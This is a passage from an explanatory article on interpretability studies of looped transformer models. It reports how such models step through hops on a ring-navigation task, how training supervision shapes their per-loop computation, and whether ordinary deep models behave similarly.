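In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the lookup above. A prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes, and the model must output the node reached after a given number of hops. They trained small models on up to 15 hops without showing them the intermediate nodes.

A four-layer block that looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model with eight times the weights and the same settings learned it in none. With a lower learning rate, the looped model again succeeded in five runs and the ordinary one in four. Looping therefore mainly made the task easier to learn. The looped models also had a label for each loop and different starting weights, which may have helped.

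Probes showed that the looped models moved through the hops step by step. With 16 loops for eight hops, the model advanced about one hop per loop in two of the three runs examined and finished by loop 12. With eight loops, it still advanced roughly one hop per loop. With only four, it fitted several hops into a single loop.

The copying test gave weaker evidence for separate steps. With two prompts that shared a ring but had different starting nodes, the model finished the copied walk and gave that walk's answer. As in the example with the managers, this doesn't rule out refinement. With two different rings, the model followed the second ring from the copied node in only one of five runs, and never in the version with 16 loops. The copied vectors may not contain everything the model needs for its next hop. The main evidence for separate steps is the order in which the nodes appear.

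Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found more variety. They trained a two-layer block to take eight hops in eight loops and checked only the final answer. The model moved one node per loop on some inputs and two on others, but reached the same target. With only six loops, it moved at an irregular pace. When run for extra loops, the models stayed on the answer, so they first carried out steps and then held a result.

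The state that enters a loop can determine how many nodes the model advances. Jiaju Wu and colleagues left the block's weights unchanged and trained a linear map to adjust the state just before one additional loop. One map made the model advance one node in 99.6% of tests, compared with 48.2% without a map. Another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. Copying the attention patterns from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The same weights can therefore perform different operations, depending largely on the attention patterns.

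Training determines which of these operations the block learns. The researchers trained five pairs of models on the eight-hop task, giving one model in each pair only the final answer and the other the correct node after every loop. When run for a ninth loop, the models trained only on the final answer stayed at the same node, while those trained on every node took another hop. Ouro showed a similar contrast after further training on a task that involves removing pairs of opposite words one at a time. It removed one pair per loop when supervised at every loop, but when supervised only at the end, it had 255 of 256 answers right by loop 3.

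### Do these findings apply to ordinary models?

A staircase in one model can't be assumed in another. On the ring task, where the steps appear depends on how the model was trained, even at the same depth. The ordinary 32-layer model that learned the task with a lower learning rate showed no intermediate nodes in its first 25 layers on four-hop questions. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained the model to predict the next token at layers 8, 16 and 24, it developed an uneven staircase.

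The evidence from Ouro's early convergence has a similar limit. Ouro is trained to make a good prediction after every loop, whereas an ordinary model is trained only on its final output. One layer before the end of the last loop, Ouro's prediction matched the final word only 71% of the time, less often than at the end of loop 3. Finished predictions appear at the points where the model is trained to produce them, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of how early an ordinary model finishes.

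Looped models can also use the same stored facts on every pass, so a lookup that succeeds in a looped model may fail in an ordinary model of equal depth.

Wang and Reid compared how layers in Ouro affect the final output. Two runs of the same layer in different loops had no more similar effects than two layers picked at random (cosine similarity was 0.68 for the same layer and 0.71 for random pairs). A layer's effect depended only on its position in the whole sequence of 192 layer steps, as it would in an ordinary deep network. When they instead measured each layer's effect on the end of its own loop, the loops closely resembled each other.

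Ordinary models whose layers have become similar are the most likely to behave like looped ones. The 24-layer model trained with the penalty on differences between blocks is one example, and models that grow by copying layers during training may be another. Probing such models on the ring task would show how similar the blocks must be before a staircase appears.
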